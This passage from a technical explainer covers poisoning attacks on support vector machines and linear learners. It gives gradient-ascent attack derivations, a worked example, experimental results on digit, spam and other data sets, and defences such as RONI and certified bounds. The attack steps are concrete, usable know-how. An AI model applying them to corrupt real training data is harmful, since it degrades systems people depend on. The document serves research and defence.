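where both sums run over the margin support vectors. These are ordinary linear equations, one more than there are margin support vectors, with equally many unknowns. The right-hand side is the disturbance that the moving attack point causes at each margin support vector, and the unknowns are the adjustments that cancel it.

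The idea comes from a method for adding examples to an SVM without retraining it. In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, Cauwenberghs and Poggio give a new example a weight of 0 and gradually raise it, adjusting the weights of the margin support vectors so that all the earlier examples still satisfy the optimality conditions. They call these adjustments "adiabatic", a physics term for changes slow enough to keep a system in equilibrium. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov apply the same reasoning to a change in an example's position.

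### From the response to the gradient

Once the attacker knows how the weights respond, the change in a validation example's score follows from the formula for f:

f′(xₖ) = β_c K′(xₖ, x_c) + Σ βⱼ′ K(xₖ, xⱼ) + b′

The first term is the direct effect of moving the attack point, and the rest is the effect of retraining. Because a validation example with positive loss contributes 1 − yₖ f(xₖ) to the total, the loss changes at the rate

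L′ = −Σ yₖ f′(xₖ)

where the sum covers only the validation examples with positive loss. Repeating the calculation for each feature gives the gradient, which points in the direction of the steepest increase. The matrix on the left of the linear equations is the same for every feature, so the attacker has to invert it only once per step.

The gradient printed in the 2012 paper is missing the minus sign shown in the last formula. The paper defines the loss as a sum of terms −gₖ, where gₖ = yₖ f(xₖ) − 1, and works out the rate of change of gₖ correctly, but then adds up these rates without reversing their sign. Used as printed, the formula would move the attack point in the direction that reduces the victim's loss. Classification error went up in the paper's experiments, so the mistake is probably in the text, not the code.

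Biggio and colleagues restated the formula in 2014, again without the minus sign. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) includes the sign in a simplified version of the same gradient. That version agrees with the derivation above if its weight for the attack point includes the label, as β does here.

Every term of the gradient is proportional to the attack point's weight. A larger C penalises violations more heavily and lets that weight grow, so the SVM tends to be easier to poison. If the attack point becomes a reserve point, its weight and the gradient are zero, and the attack stalls. SecML, a software library that includes this attack, returns a zero gradient in that case.

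### A worked example

A small example with a linear SVM and C = 1 illustrates both parts of the gradient. The training set has two points at (1, 0) labelled +1 and two at (−1, 0) labelled −1. Trained on this clean data, the SVM learns f(x) = x₁, which has a vertical boundary. The attacker then adds a point at (1, q) labelled −1.

Assume for now that the four genuine points lie on the edge of the margin and that the attack point violates it. The scores at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) must then be 1 and −1, so w₁ + b = 1 and −w₁ + b = −1. This gives w₁ = 1 and b = 0. For a linear SVM, w is the sum of the training points multiplied by their β. Only the attack point has a second coordinate, and its β is −1, so w₂ = −q. The poisoned SVM is therefore

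f(x) = x₁ − q·x₂

To check the assumption, we can give each point at (1, 0) a weight of 0.75 and each point at (−1, 0) a weight of 0.25. These weights make w₁ equal 1 and balance the classes, and both are between 0 and C. The attack point has a score of 1 − q², and it violates the margin as long as this score is above −1, so q must be below √2.

The validation set consists of the four points (±1, ±1), each labeled with the sign of its first coordinate. The scores of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 1 − q and q − 1, so each has a loss of q. The other two points have no loss, so the total is 2q. Once q exceeds 1, the SVM misclassifies (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are half the validation set.

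Beyond √2 the attack point no longer violates the margin, and its weight falls below C. Solving the conditions again for that case gives w₂ = −2/q and a loss of 4/q:

| q | Learned score f(x) | Weight of the attack point | Hinge loss | Validation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.2 | x₁ − 1.2x₂ | 1 | 2.4 | 2 of 4 |
| √2 | x₁ − 1.41x₂ | 1 | 2.83 | 2 of 4 |
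| 3 | x₁ − 0.67x₂ | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0 of 4 |

The first row is a plain label flip, a copy of a genuine point with the wrong label. It doesn't change the boundary, because the SVM compensates by giving more weight to the genuine points at (1, 0). Moving the same point up by 1.2 ruins the classifier.

The difference follows from the linear equations. When the attack point moves up, K′(xᵢ, x_c) is the second coordinate of xᵢ, which is zero for every genuine point. This makes the right-hand sides all zero, so retraining changes nothing and only the direct effect remains. The score of (1, 1) falls at a rate of 1, and the score of (−1, −1) rises at the same rate. With the minus sign, L′ is 2, which matches the loss of 2q, whereas the formula as printed gives −2.

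When the attack point moves to the right, the direct effect is just as large, but this time the weights of the margin support vectors also change. The total weight at each of the two genuine positions rises by half a unit for every unit of movement, which exactly cancels the direct effect. The genuine data can keep the boundary from shifting horizontally because the points differ in that direction, but they can't keep it from shifting vertically because they all have the same vertical position.

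The paper's formula cannot handle this example because it uses the inverse of the kernel matrix of the margin support vectors. Once the labels are multiplied in, every entry of that matrix is 1, so it has no inverse. Even without duplicate points, the matrix has no inverse when the kernel is linear and there are more margin support vectors than features. The full set of linear equations can still have a unique solution, as it does here if each pair of identical points is treated as one point with twice the maximum weight.

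### The algorithm

The 2012 paper calls the class of the attack point's label the attacking class and the other class the attacked class. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy any example from the attacked class and flip its label. This is the first version of the attack point.
3. Add the attack point to the training data and update the SVM.
4. Solve the linear equations and calculate the gradient of the validation loss.
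5. Move the attack point a fixed short distance in the direction of the gradient.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the loss increases by less than a chosen threshold.

Copying the starting point from the attacked class puts it deep inside the wrong class, where it violates the margin and gets the full weight C. The attacker could start elsewhere, but a point too close to its own class's side of the boundary may become a reserve point after a few steps.

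For step 3, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov use Cauwenberghs and Poggio's incremental method, which produces the same SVM as full retraining. The method raises the new point's weight until some training point is about to change group, then updates the groups. It repeats this until the new point reaches the edge of the margin or has the full weight. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker with enough computing time can retrain the SVM at each step instead.

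In the worked example, the algorithm has to start slightly away from the plain label flip at q = 0, because all four validation points are exactly on the edge of the margin there. None has a positive loss, so the calculated gradient is zero. Real data would rarely be so symmetrical. Starting at q = 0.1 and moving in steps of 0.1, the point reaches q = 1.4, where the loss is 2.8. The next step takes it past √2 and the loss drops to 2.67, so the algorithm stops at q = 1.5. The SVM then misclassifies half the validation points.

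### Why the steps have to be small

The same attack fails with steps of 1 instead of 0.1. The point moves from 0.1 to 1.1 and then to 2.1, where the loss has fallen from 2.2 to 1.9. The algorithm stops there, and the resulting SVM classifies every validation point correctly.

The long step fails because it moves the attack point from the error support vectors to the margin support vectors. The gradient predicts the SVM's response only while every point stays in its group. Cauwenberghs and Poggio can calculate how far to raise a new point's weight before any point changes group, because the other weights change in proportion. When the attack point moves, its kernel values change too, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found the longest safe step hard to calculate in general. They also rejected line search, the usual technique of trying several step lengths and keeping the best, because updating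 the SVM after a long step may take too much computation.

The paper does not mention a further reason for caution near a change of group. If the attack point is itself a margin support vector, its score must stay equal to its label as it moves, and differentiating that condition produces terms the published derivation omits. The gradient is therefore exact only while the attack point violates the margin.

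### Local maxima and the box

Gradient ascent may not find the attack point that causes the highest loss. The loss is not a concave function of the attack point's position, so it can have several peaks, and the one the algorithm climbs depends on where it starts. It can also stop on a ridge, as it does in the worked example, where it reaches a loss of 2.8 near (1, 1.4). An attack point at (1.9, 1.7) would cause a loss of 3.4, but the algorithm never finds it because the sideways component of the gradient is zero along its whole path.

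The method therefore finds a damaging training point, but not necessarily the most damaging one. Biggio and colleagues ran the attack on single digits five times from different starting points and kept the best result. An efficient method is unlikely to guarantee the true maximum, because bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov optimise several attack points one after another, which may miss more damaging combinations.

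With a linear kernel, the algorithm may also keep moving the attack point outward, since a distant point can shift the decision boundary more than a nearby one. Biggio and colleagues prevent this by confining the point to a box, with a minimum and a maximum for each feature. If a step takes the point outside the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. In their two-dimensional test, the box was a square, and the attack point ended up in a corner.

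The 2012 paper justifies confining the attack point to a box by calling the error surface for the linear kernel unbounded. The point can move over an unbounded area, but the loss has an upper limit. Setting w and b to zero gives a training objective of C times the number of training examples, so the trained classifier's objective can never be higher than that. This limits the weights, and therefore the validation loss, however far away the attack point is. The box is still useful because real features have limits, such as the fixed range of a pixel's values.

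### Why kernels are no obstacle

A kernel such as the RBF implicitly maps examples into a space with many more dimensions, and earlier attacks on kernel methods had to construct their points in that space. This seriously limited the attacks, because an attacker can only submit actual inputs, and a point in that space may not correspond to any input.

The gradient avoids the problem because it never refers to the larger space. It uses only the kernel values between pairs of examples and the rate at which those values change when the attack point's features change. For the common kernels, these rates are simple:

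| Kernel K(xᵢ, x_c) | Gradient with respect to x_c |
|---|---|
| Linear: xᵢ·x_c | xᵢ |
| Polynomial: (xᵢ·x_c + R)ᵖ | p(xᵢ·x_c + R)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ |
| RBF: exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²) | 2γ K(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c) |

The method also works with any other kernel that changes smoothly with the input. With the RBF kernel, the gradient fades as the attack point moves away from the other examples, because K falls towards zero. A very distant point has almost no direct effect on the scores of other examples, so the attack is less likely to move the point towards infinity. The two-dimensional test used the confining square only for the linear kernel.

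### From SVMs to other learners

Nothing in the argument depends on the hinge loss except the three groups of training points. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended it to a broad family of learners that minimise a convex function. At the minimum, the gradient of the training objective with respect to the model's parameters θ is zero, and it has to stay zero when the data change. Differentiating this condition gives

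θ′ = −H⁻¹G

where G is the direct effect of the altered data on that gradient, and H is the matrix of the objective's second derivatives. H measures how strongly the training data and the penalty on large weights resist a change in each direction. The formula requires H to have an inverse, which it does, for example, in logistic regression with a penalty on the weights.

Mei and Zhu also changed the attacker's task from adding one point that causes as many errors as possible to making small edits to existing data that steer the learner towards a chosen model. In one experiment, the attacker altered measurements of 1,600 wines so that an SVM would treat alcohol as almost the only sign of quality. The optimised attack reached this goal with a total change of 370 on Mei and Zhu's scale, compared with 515 for a simpler method.

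The clearest example is a linear regression on the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The attacker wants to hide the real trend, a decline of about 0.1 days a year. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters nearly every year slightly, by no more than about 5 days. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, by about 170 days, which would be obvious to anyone who looked at the data. The best attack therefore depends heavily on which measure the attacker minimises.

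The SVM gradient that Mei and Zhu give is less complete than the 2012 gradient. It treats the weights α as constants, so it omits how α changes for the margin support vectors as the attack point moves. In the worked example, it would predict that moving the attack point to the right changes the relative weights of the features, but the boundary actually stays where it is.

The 2012 attack holds C fixed, but in practice a victim often chooses such settings by testing several values on validation data. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) extends the attack by including this choice in the victim's problem, so the attack point can influence the settings as well as the boundary.

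### Influence functions

Statisticians had developed much the same calculation in the 1970s and 1980s to find which observations a fitted model depends on most. Their influence functions estimate how the model would change if one observation counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning and used it to explain predictions, find mislabelled training data and construct attacks. They describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to those of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov and of Mei and Zhu.

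For a model with many parameters, H is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient of the test loss, which takes far less computation. This let them attack a neural network that distinguished dogs from fish, although they retrained only its last layer. By changing one of 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to see, they reversed the network's prediction for 57% of the 591 test images it had classified correctly. Changing two training images raised this to 77%. Each attack targeted a single test image, which is much easier than raising the error on a whole validation set.

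The hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. When Koh and Liang set the missing derivatives to zero for a linear SVM, they greatly overestimated the influence of individual training points, because H then omits the resistance of the margin support vectors, as Mei and Zhu's formula does. Using a slightly rounded kink solved the problem, and the predicted changes in loss then correlated at 0.95 with the changes after retraining. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did not need this rounding because their equations explicitly keep the margin support vectors on the edge of the margin.

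Koh and Liang also observed that their attacks moved training images in directions where the rest of the training data varied little. The attack point in the worked example does the same when it moves upwards. They expected such attacks to become harder as the number of training examples grows.

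## How well did the computed attack work, and how realistic was it?

In the runs that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov chose to show, a single attack point raised a linear SVM's error on handwritten digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. The SVM was trained on only 100 images, and the attacker knew all of them and could give the attack point a false label. Later researchers attacked linear classifiers on other data with planted points equal to 3% of the training set, and error rose by about 2 to 33 percentage points.

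### Two clouds of points

The first test in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses artificial two-dimensional data. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the centres are 3 units apart. The clouds overlap slightly, so even an ideal boundary would misclassify about 2.6% of new points. The training set has 25 points from each class, so one attack point is 2% of the poisoned data.

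Biggio, Nelson and Laskov mapped the hinge loss on 1,000 validation points and the actual error for each position of the attack point. The two maps looked alike, which supports their choice to maximise the loss instead of the error. Gradient ascent ended at a high point on both. With the RBF kernel, it happened to find the position with the highest error on the map.

### Sevens that turn into ones

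The main test used three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. The SVM had a linear kernel and C = 1. The attacker measured the loss on 500 validation images, and the final error was measured on MNIST's separate test images.

Each attack started from a genuine image with the wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 1. As the algorithm changed the pixels, the image came to look more like the digit it was labelled as. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened, the bottom of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and a ring of grey noise appeared around the 4, like the outline of a 0.

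At the first step the attack point is still an unaltered image, so the error there shows the effect of a random label flip. Changing the pixels then raised the error much further. But this comparison favours the computed attack. An attacker who can retrain the SVM repeatedly could also try many label flips and keep the most damaging one, and the paper does not report how much damage that would do.

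The error was usually higher on the validation images than on the test images. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attributed this to the smaller validation sample. The attacker also picks the attack point for its effect on the 500 validation images, so some of the damage will be specific to them.

The 15–20% error was the best result of five attempts from different starting images, as Biggio and colleagues explained in 2014. An attacker with full knowledge could also make several attempts and keep the best, so the figure is a fair measure of what such an attacker could achieve, but it overstates the effect of a typical attempt. In a second experiment, which averaged many runs without restarts, the attacker needed to supply at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error, or about four to six attack points instead of one.

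In that experiment the error rose steadily as the attacker added points, but it varied widely from run to run. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov blamed the small training and validation sets for the variation.

### Does the attacker need the training data?

The 2012 paper assumes that the attacker knows the training data, which it calls "generally, an unrealistic assumption". It defends this as a worst case and suggests that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. For example, someone attacking a network intrusion detector could record traffic from the same network.

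Biggio and colleagues left the test of this idea to future work. Their 2014 chapter tests an evasion attack with realistic data and limited knowledge. The attacker disguised malicious PDF files and had only 100 sample files from which to build a copy of the victim's SVM, yet the attack worked almost as well as with full knowledge. This does not establish that poisoning would work under the same conditions, because a poisoner has to predict where the boundary will go after retraining, while an evader needs a rough idea of where it already is. For poisoning, the chapter repeats the digit experiments.

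Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) provided better evidence in *The Hammer and the Nut*, where they asked whether an attacker needs the 2012 calculation when the victim is a linear classifier. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, estimates where the examples of one class lie closest together and places attack points there with the other class's label. Each attack point is a weighted mixture of genuine examples. The method doesn't train a classifier, and it uses a separate sample instead of the victim's training data.

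In a two-dimensional illustration, BetaPoisoning places its attack points far from the position that would do the most damage. But Cinà and colleagues compared it with the 2012 attack on the digits 9 against 8 and 4 against 0, using 400 training images, and found that it did about as much damage. It sometimes did more when C was 100. Both attacks were more effective against an SVM with the larger C.

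So an attacker can poison a linear classifier without having its training data or calculating how its boundary will change. But the separate sample also came from MNIST, and a real attacker's sample might resemble the victim's data less closely.

### Who would label a seven as a one?

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov describe the assumption that the attacker controls the labels as an important practical limitation. If people label the data, the attacker can submit any example but cannot be sure it will get the label the attack needs. Their example is a spam filter whose users label the messages.

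The SVM attack begins with a false label that someone has to accept. The label may become more plausible as the 7 changes into something like a 1, but the researchers did not ask anyone to label the finished images. They proposed that future attacks include a constraint to ensure the example would fool whoever labels it. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes doesn't have this problem, because its emails do harm when they are correctly labeled as spam.

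Sometimes nobody checks the labels on training data. The 2012 paper mentions honeypots, decoy machines that collect malware for use as training data. If a detector treats everything a honeypot collects as malware, an attacker can get a harmless file labeled as malware by sending it to the honeypot. The attacker could get only the malware label this way, which would suit an attempt to make the detector block legitimate files.

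### From numbers to a real object

The algorithm returns a list of feature values, and the attacker has to produce an input with those values. This is easy for MNIST because each feature is the brightness of one pixel, so the list is already a picture. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov note that spam filtering software may process and rescale a message in ways that are hard to reverse, and they leave this problem open.

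In their discussion of evasion, Biggio and colleagues suggest a way to bring a real file or message close to the desired feature values. At each step, the attacker tries edits to the file or message and keeps the one that brings its features closest to those values. The researchers did not try this for poisoning.

A point whose features all stay within their minimum and maximum values may still not correspond to any possible object. If the features are word frequencies, for instance, the limits allow a point where every word has its highest observed frequency, and there may be no real message close to it. Here too the dictionary attack is simpler, because the attacker types the words and the filter turns them directly into features.

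### Does the small training set exaggerate the effect?

The attack is most effective in directions where the genuine data do not vary, as in the worked example with two features. A digit image has 784 features, but 100 images can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so in at least 685 directions no genuine training image constrains the boundary. New images do vary in some of those directions, and a boundary that tilts in them will misclassify some new images. A larger training set leaves the attacker fewer such directions.

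In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier tests for using very small samples, such as heavily reduced versions of the 1-against-7 digits. They used four newer methods to attack a linear SVM on this pair, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training set. The strongest attack raised the error from 1.2% to 3.6%. In the 2012 setting, 4–6% contamination raised the error to 15–20%. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that using only 100 training images contributed a lot to the 2012 result.

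Cinà and colleagues' experiment with colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection does not settle whether the attack works on larger data sets, although they present it as evidence that it does. The photographs have more features, 3,072 each, but the training sets contained only 300 photographs.

A small training set is not the only thing that makes a classifier vulnerable, as another set of experiments shows. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attacked a close relative of the linear SVM on eight data sets. They added attack points equal to 5% or more of the training set, half in each class. The training sizes in this table follow from the 30% of each data set that they used for training:

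| Data set | Training examples | Accuracy lost at 5% | Accuracy lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fragments | about 64 | 1.5 points | 17.1 points |
| Radar signals | about 105 | 2.7 points | 9.9 points |
| Breast cancer | about 205 | 1.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Colleges | about 233 | 14.4 points | 18.5 points |
| Orange juice purchases | about 321 | 3.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Stock market | about 375 | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
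| Banknotes | about 412 | 13.2 points | 28.7 points |
| Spam | about 1,380 | 26.0 points | 26.7 points |

At 5%, the three smallest training sets lost less than 3 points, and the largest lost the most. (The stock market classifier had little to lose, since its accuracy was 51% before the attack.)

This does not mean that more data makes a classifier easier to poison. The data sets differ in many ways besides size, and the total penalty on large weights was the same for all of them. As Costa and colleagues point out, such a penalty is smaller per example when there are more examples. The SVM results suggest that a weaker penalty makes an attack easier.

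### Why some data sets resist

Suya and colleagues looked for the properties that make a data set vulnerable to poisoning. The four attacks they tested usually did similar damage to a given data set, but the damage varied widely between data sets. They explain this variation with an upper limit on the error that any attack can cause.

The victim picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and planted data together. The poisoned classifier's total therefore cannot be higher than the total for the original, clean classifier on the same data. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, this gives

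error after poisoning ≤ L + ε × ℓ(S)

where L is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data and ε is the number of planted points per clean point. S is the width of the region where the attacker may place points, measured by how much the clean classifier's score can change across it. ℓ(S) limits the loss on one planted point, and for the hinge loss it equals 1 + S. If L is 0.02 and ε is 0.03, the error cannot exceed 11% when S is 2. When S is 19, the limit is 62%, which offers little protection.

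A data set should therefore resist poisoning if its classes are far apart, if the examples in each class have similar scores, and if the attacker has little room. Suya and colleagues compared the distance between the classes' average scores with the spread of scores within a class, and also with S. These are their results for the linear SVM:

| Data set | Error before attack | Increase in error | Distance ÷ spread | Distance ÷ S |
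|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron email, borderline messages removed | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

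Low error before the attack does not show that a classifier can withstand it. Removing the 3% of messages nearest the boundary made the Enron classifier almost perfect on clean mail, but the attack still raised its error by 33 percentage points. The Adult classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time before the attack, and its error rose only slightly.

The two ratios track the damage well, but for Adult they count only the test examples that the clean classifier gets right. Adult has a high initial error, and when Suya and colleagues included all its test examples, the ratios no longer matched the small increase in error. They describe the overall pattern as a correlation, not as proof of cause. The upper limit cannot prove cause, because a high limit does not mean that any attack reaches it.

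The best attack on a simplified classifier with one feature can be worked out exactly. It puts every planted point at one end or the other of the permitted range, with the label that contradicts its position. The 2012 attack behaved similarly on the artificial data, where the attack point against the linear SVM ended up in a corner of the box it was confined to.

Spam filtering is the most vulnerable task in both tables. Costa and colleagues found the largest loss at 5% on spam data, and Suya and colleagues found by far the largest increases on the Enron mail. The digits that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used are among the data least affected by poisoning when the training set is larger. Testing on email might have given them a stronger result, but they would then have had to turn the optimised features into actual messages.

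### How close do the attacks come to the worst case?

Gradient ascent can miss the most damaging attack point, so a weak result may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor. Determining which requires an exact solution, and recent attempts to compute one have succeeded only on very small problems. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025), which studies a form of linear regression, commercial software could find the optimum only for a toy version with one attack point and at most two features of each type.

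In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attack, every step of training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. They applied it to linear SVMs with 80 and 100 training examples, about as many as in the 2012 digit test, but each example had only four or nine features instead of 784. For label flips on the set of 100, the software could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. The proof also holds only for one fixed starting point and one fixed order of the training data.

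Costa and colleagues tried to prove that their attacks on logistic regression were optimal. None of their 128 one-hour runs succeeded, but the runs did set limits on how much stronger an attack of the same kind could be. On the spam data at 5% poisoning, no such attack could raise the classifier's loss more than about 6% above the best one they found, so their search had come close to the worst case. On the breast cancer data the limit was 62%, so a much stronger attack may exist, although the best one they found lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

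## Which defences stopped these attacks, and which did not?

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence that tests each message before the filter trains on it, caught every dictionary attack message in two experiments, but it removed at most a quarter of the messages in focused attacks. When the attacker knew half or more of the target's words, about four in five targeted emails were still classified as spam or unsure. Later defences for support vector machines (SVMs) reduced the damage from label flips, and some recent methods can prove a limit on the damage, usually for small contamination rates or small models.

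### Testing a message before training on it

To test a candidate message, the defender trains one filter without it and another with it, then compares their errors on other labelled mail. If the filter trained with the message does substantially worse, the defender discards the message.

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues did this with training sets of only 20 messages. They tested each pair of filters on 50 other messages and averaged the results over five random samples. With so small a training set, the harm from a single message is easy to see. Suppose the set contains ten ham and ten spam messages, and a word appears only in one of the ham messages. The word scores 0.25, which is evidence of ham. Adding one dictionary message raises that score to 0.48, where SpamBayes ignores the word. Every dictionary word that the filter had never seen gets a score of 0.75.

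The group tested RONI on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, out of about 25. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values would therefore have caught every attack message without rejecting any of the ordinary spam. However, the group found this gap after seeing the results, and did not test how often RONI would reject ordinary ham.

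Barreno and colleagues corrected both weaknesses in 2010. They set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages for calibration from a mailbox of about 1,000 and measured how each one changed the filter's accuracy. They rejected any candidate whose effect on either ham or spam was more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages. Each test used three pairs of training and test sets, with 100 messages in each set.

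RONI again rejected every dictionary attack message, and all of them were more than five standard deviations from the median. It also rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Trained without these messages, the filter recognised 95% of ham instead of 97%, but it caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages does more harm than good. The filter performed equally well after a dictionary attack, since none of the attack messages reached its training set. Without RONI, it recognised only 47% of ham after the Usenet version of the attack.

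RONI's main drawback was that training took about a hundred times as long, because the defender had to train and test several filters for every message, although the researchers had not optimised their code or run it in parallel. RONI may also slow down learning. A new kind of spam can look more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam, so RONI might reject the examples the filter needs. Barreno and colleagues did not measure this.

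RONI also needs mostly clean mail to start with. Suppose a fraction p of the calibration messages are attacks that each do harm d, and the rest do almost no harm. The standard deviation of the harm is then d√(p(1 − p)). Once p reaches about 13%, three standard deviations exceed d, and RONI accepts further attack messages of the same kind, however large d is.

### Why focused attacks get through

In the 2008 test, RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack message targets one email that has not arrived yet, and the defender's test mail contains few of that email's distinctive words. Filters trained with and without the attack message therefore perform about equally well on the test mail.

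In 2010 it removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew 10% of the target's tokens, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. An attacker who knows more of the target includes more words that also occur in other mail, which makes the harm easier to detect. These were the verdicts on the targets after RONI, with 1% contamination:

| Share of target's tokens known | Ham without RONI | Ham with RONI | Unsure with RONI | Spam with RONI |
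|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 21% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 59% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 61% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 20% | 19% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 21% | 13% | 66% |

(The published figures for 10% add up to more than 100%.)

Removing only some of the attack messages helps little, because the rest are usually enough for the attack to work. In a mailbox with 500 ham and 500 spam messages, ten attack messages raise the spam score of a name that has appeared once in ham from 0.25 to 0.87. If RONI removes three of them, the name still scores 0.83.

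The last row suggests that RONI tends to work completely or not at all. An attacker who knows the whole target sends the same text in every attack message, so RONI probably accepts or rejects most of them together. This would explain why the share of attack messages it removed (25%) is close to the share of targets it rescued (21%).

### Adjusting the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the training set and adjusting the score thresholds the filter uses to classify email. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate email and spam, but new thresholds might separate the two if spam still scores higher.

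In this dynamic threshold defence, the defender trains a filter on half the training mail and scores the other half. For each possible threshold t, the defender calculates

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

The value g is the share of spam among all messages on the wrong side of the threshold. The defender puts the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower range for messages labelled unsure.

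In the experiment, the filter never classified ham as spam, even at 10% contamination, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even at 1% contamination, so users would have had to sort nearly all of it by hand.

The rule for the upper threshold explains part of this result. When g is 0.95, the threshold leaves 19 spam messages below it for every ham message above it, so it strongly favours protecting ham. The defence also works best when an attack raises all message scores by a similar amount. A dictionary attack instead raises the scores of rare words far more than those of common ones, so a legitimate message full of rare words can score higher than real spam.

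### Spreading the weight in an SVM

The two main SVM defences against label flips are meant to stop a few training points from dominating the boundary. The first, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, corrects the kernel matrix on the assumption that each label was flipped independently with probability μ.

An SVM calculates its weights using products of the form yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), one for each pair of training points. To allow for wrong labels, the defender trains the SVM on the expected values of these products. If each label is independently wrong with probability μ, the expected product for two different points is (1 − 2μ)² times the original, or 64% of it when μ is 10%. The product for a point paired with itself does not change, because yᵢ² is always 1.

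This correction adds a penalty proportional to the sum of αᵢ²K(xᵢ, xᵢ) to the training problem. Because the weights are squared, the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over many points. For example, with the RBF kernel, one point with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while ten points with a weight of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. More points therefore become support vectors, and each has less influence.

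The defender has to estimate μ, and a real attacker does not flip labels at random. Ambra Demontis and four colleagues, including Biggio, later proposed a more direct method in *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination*. Their SVM minimises

(largest absolute weight α) + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

Only the largest weight adds to the penalty, so the SVM can raise the others to the same level at no extra cost.

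To illustrate the method, Demontis and colleagues trained four classifiers on 60 artificial points in two dimensions. They used alfa-tilt, one of the attacks from 2014, to flip 18 of the labels, and tested the classifiers on 40 new points:

| Classifier | Error before the attack | Error with 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 3% | 60% |
| SVM with kernel correction | 5% | 48% |
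| Least-squares SVM | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 3% | 15% |

The least-squares SVM, an older variant, penalises the squared difference between each point's score and its label, so every training point has some weight.

The ranking fits the theory, but the figures come from one tiny data set, where an error rate of 15% is six wrong answers. The comparison is also uneven, because C was 1 for the first two classifiers and 0.01 for the others. Demontis and colleagues found broader support in six public data sets and a collection of about 17,000 PDF files, most of them malicious. On the PDF files, the infinity-norm SVM had the highest accuracy under the alfa-tilt attack.

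The infinity-norm SVM gives nearly every training point a weight, so unlike an ordinary SVM, it has to store nearly all of those points and compare each new example with them.

### Filtering out unusual examples

These experiments each test a defence against particular attacks, so a better attack might still defeat it. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang instead calculated a limit on the damage from any attack on a filtered training set. Their defender deletes every training example that is too far from the centre of its class, measured either directly or along the line between the two class centres, and then trains an SVM on the rest.

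The attacker's points now have to lie inside the permitted region. For any classifier, the average loss on the clean data plus the planted data is therefore at most

(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss at any permitted point)

where ε is the number of planted points per clean point. The trained SVM minimises its loss on the data, so it can do no worse than the best value of this expression over all classifiers. Suya and colleagues later used a simpler version of the argument that considers only the classifier trained on clean data.

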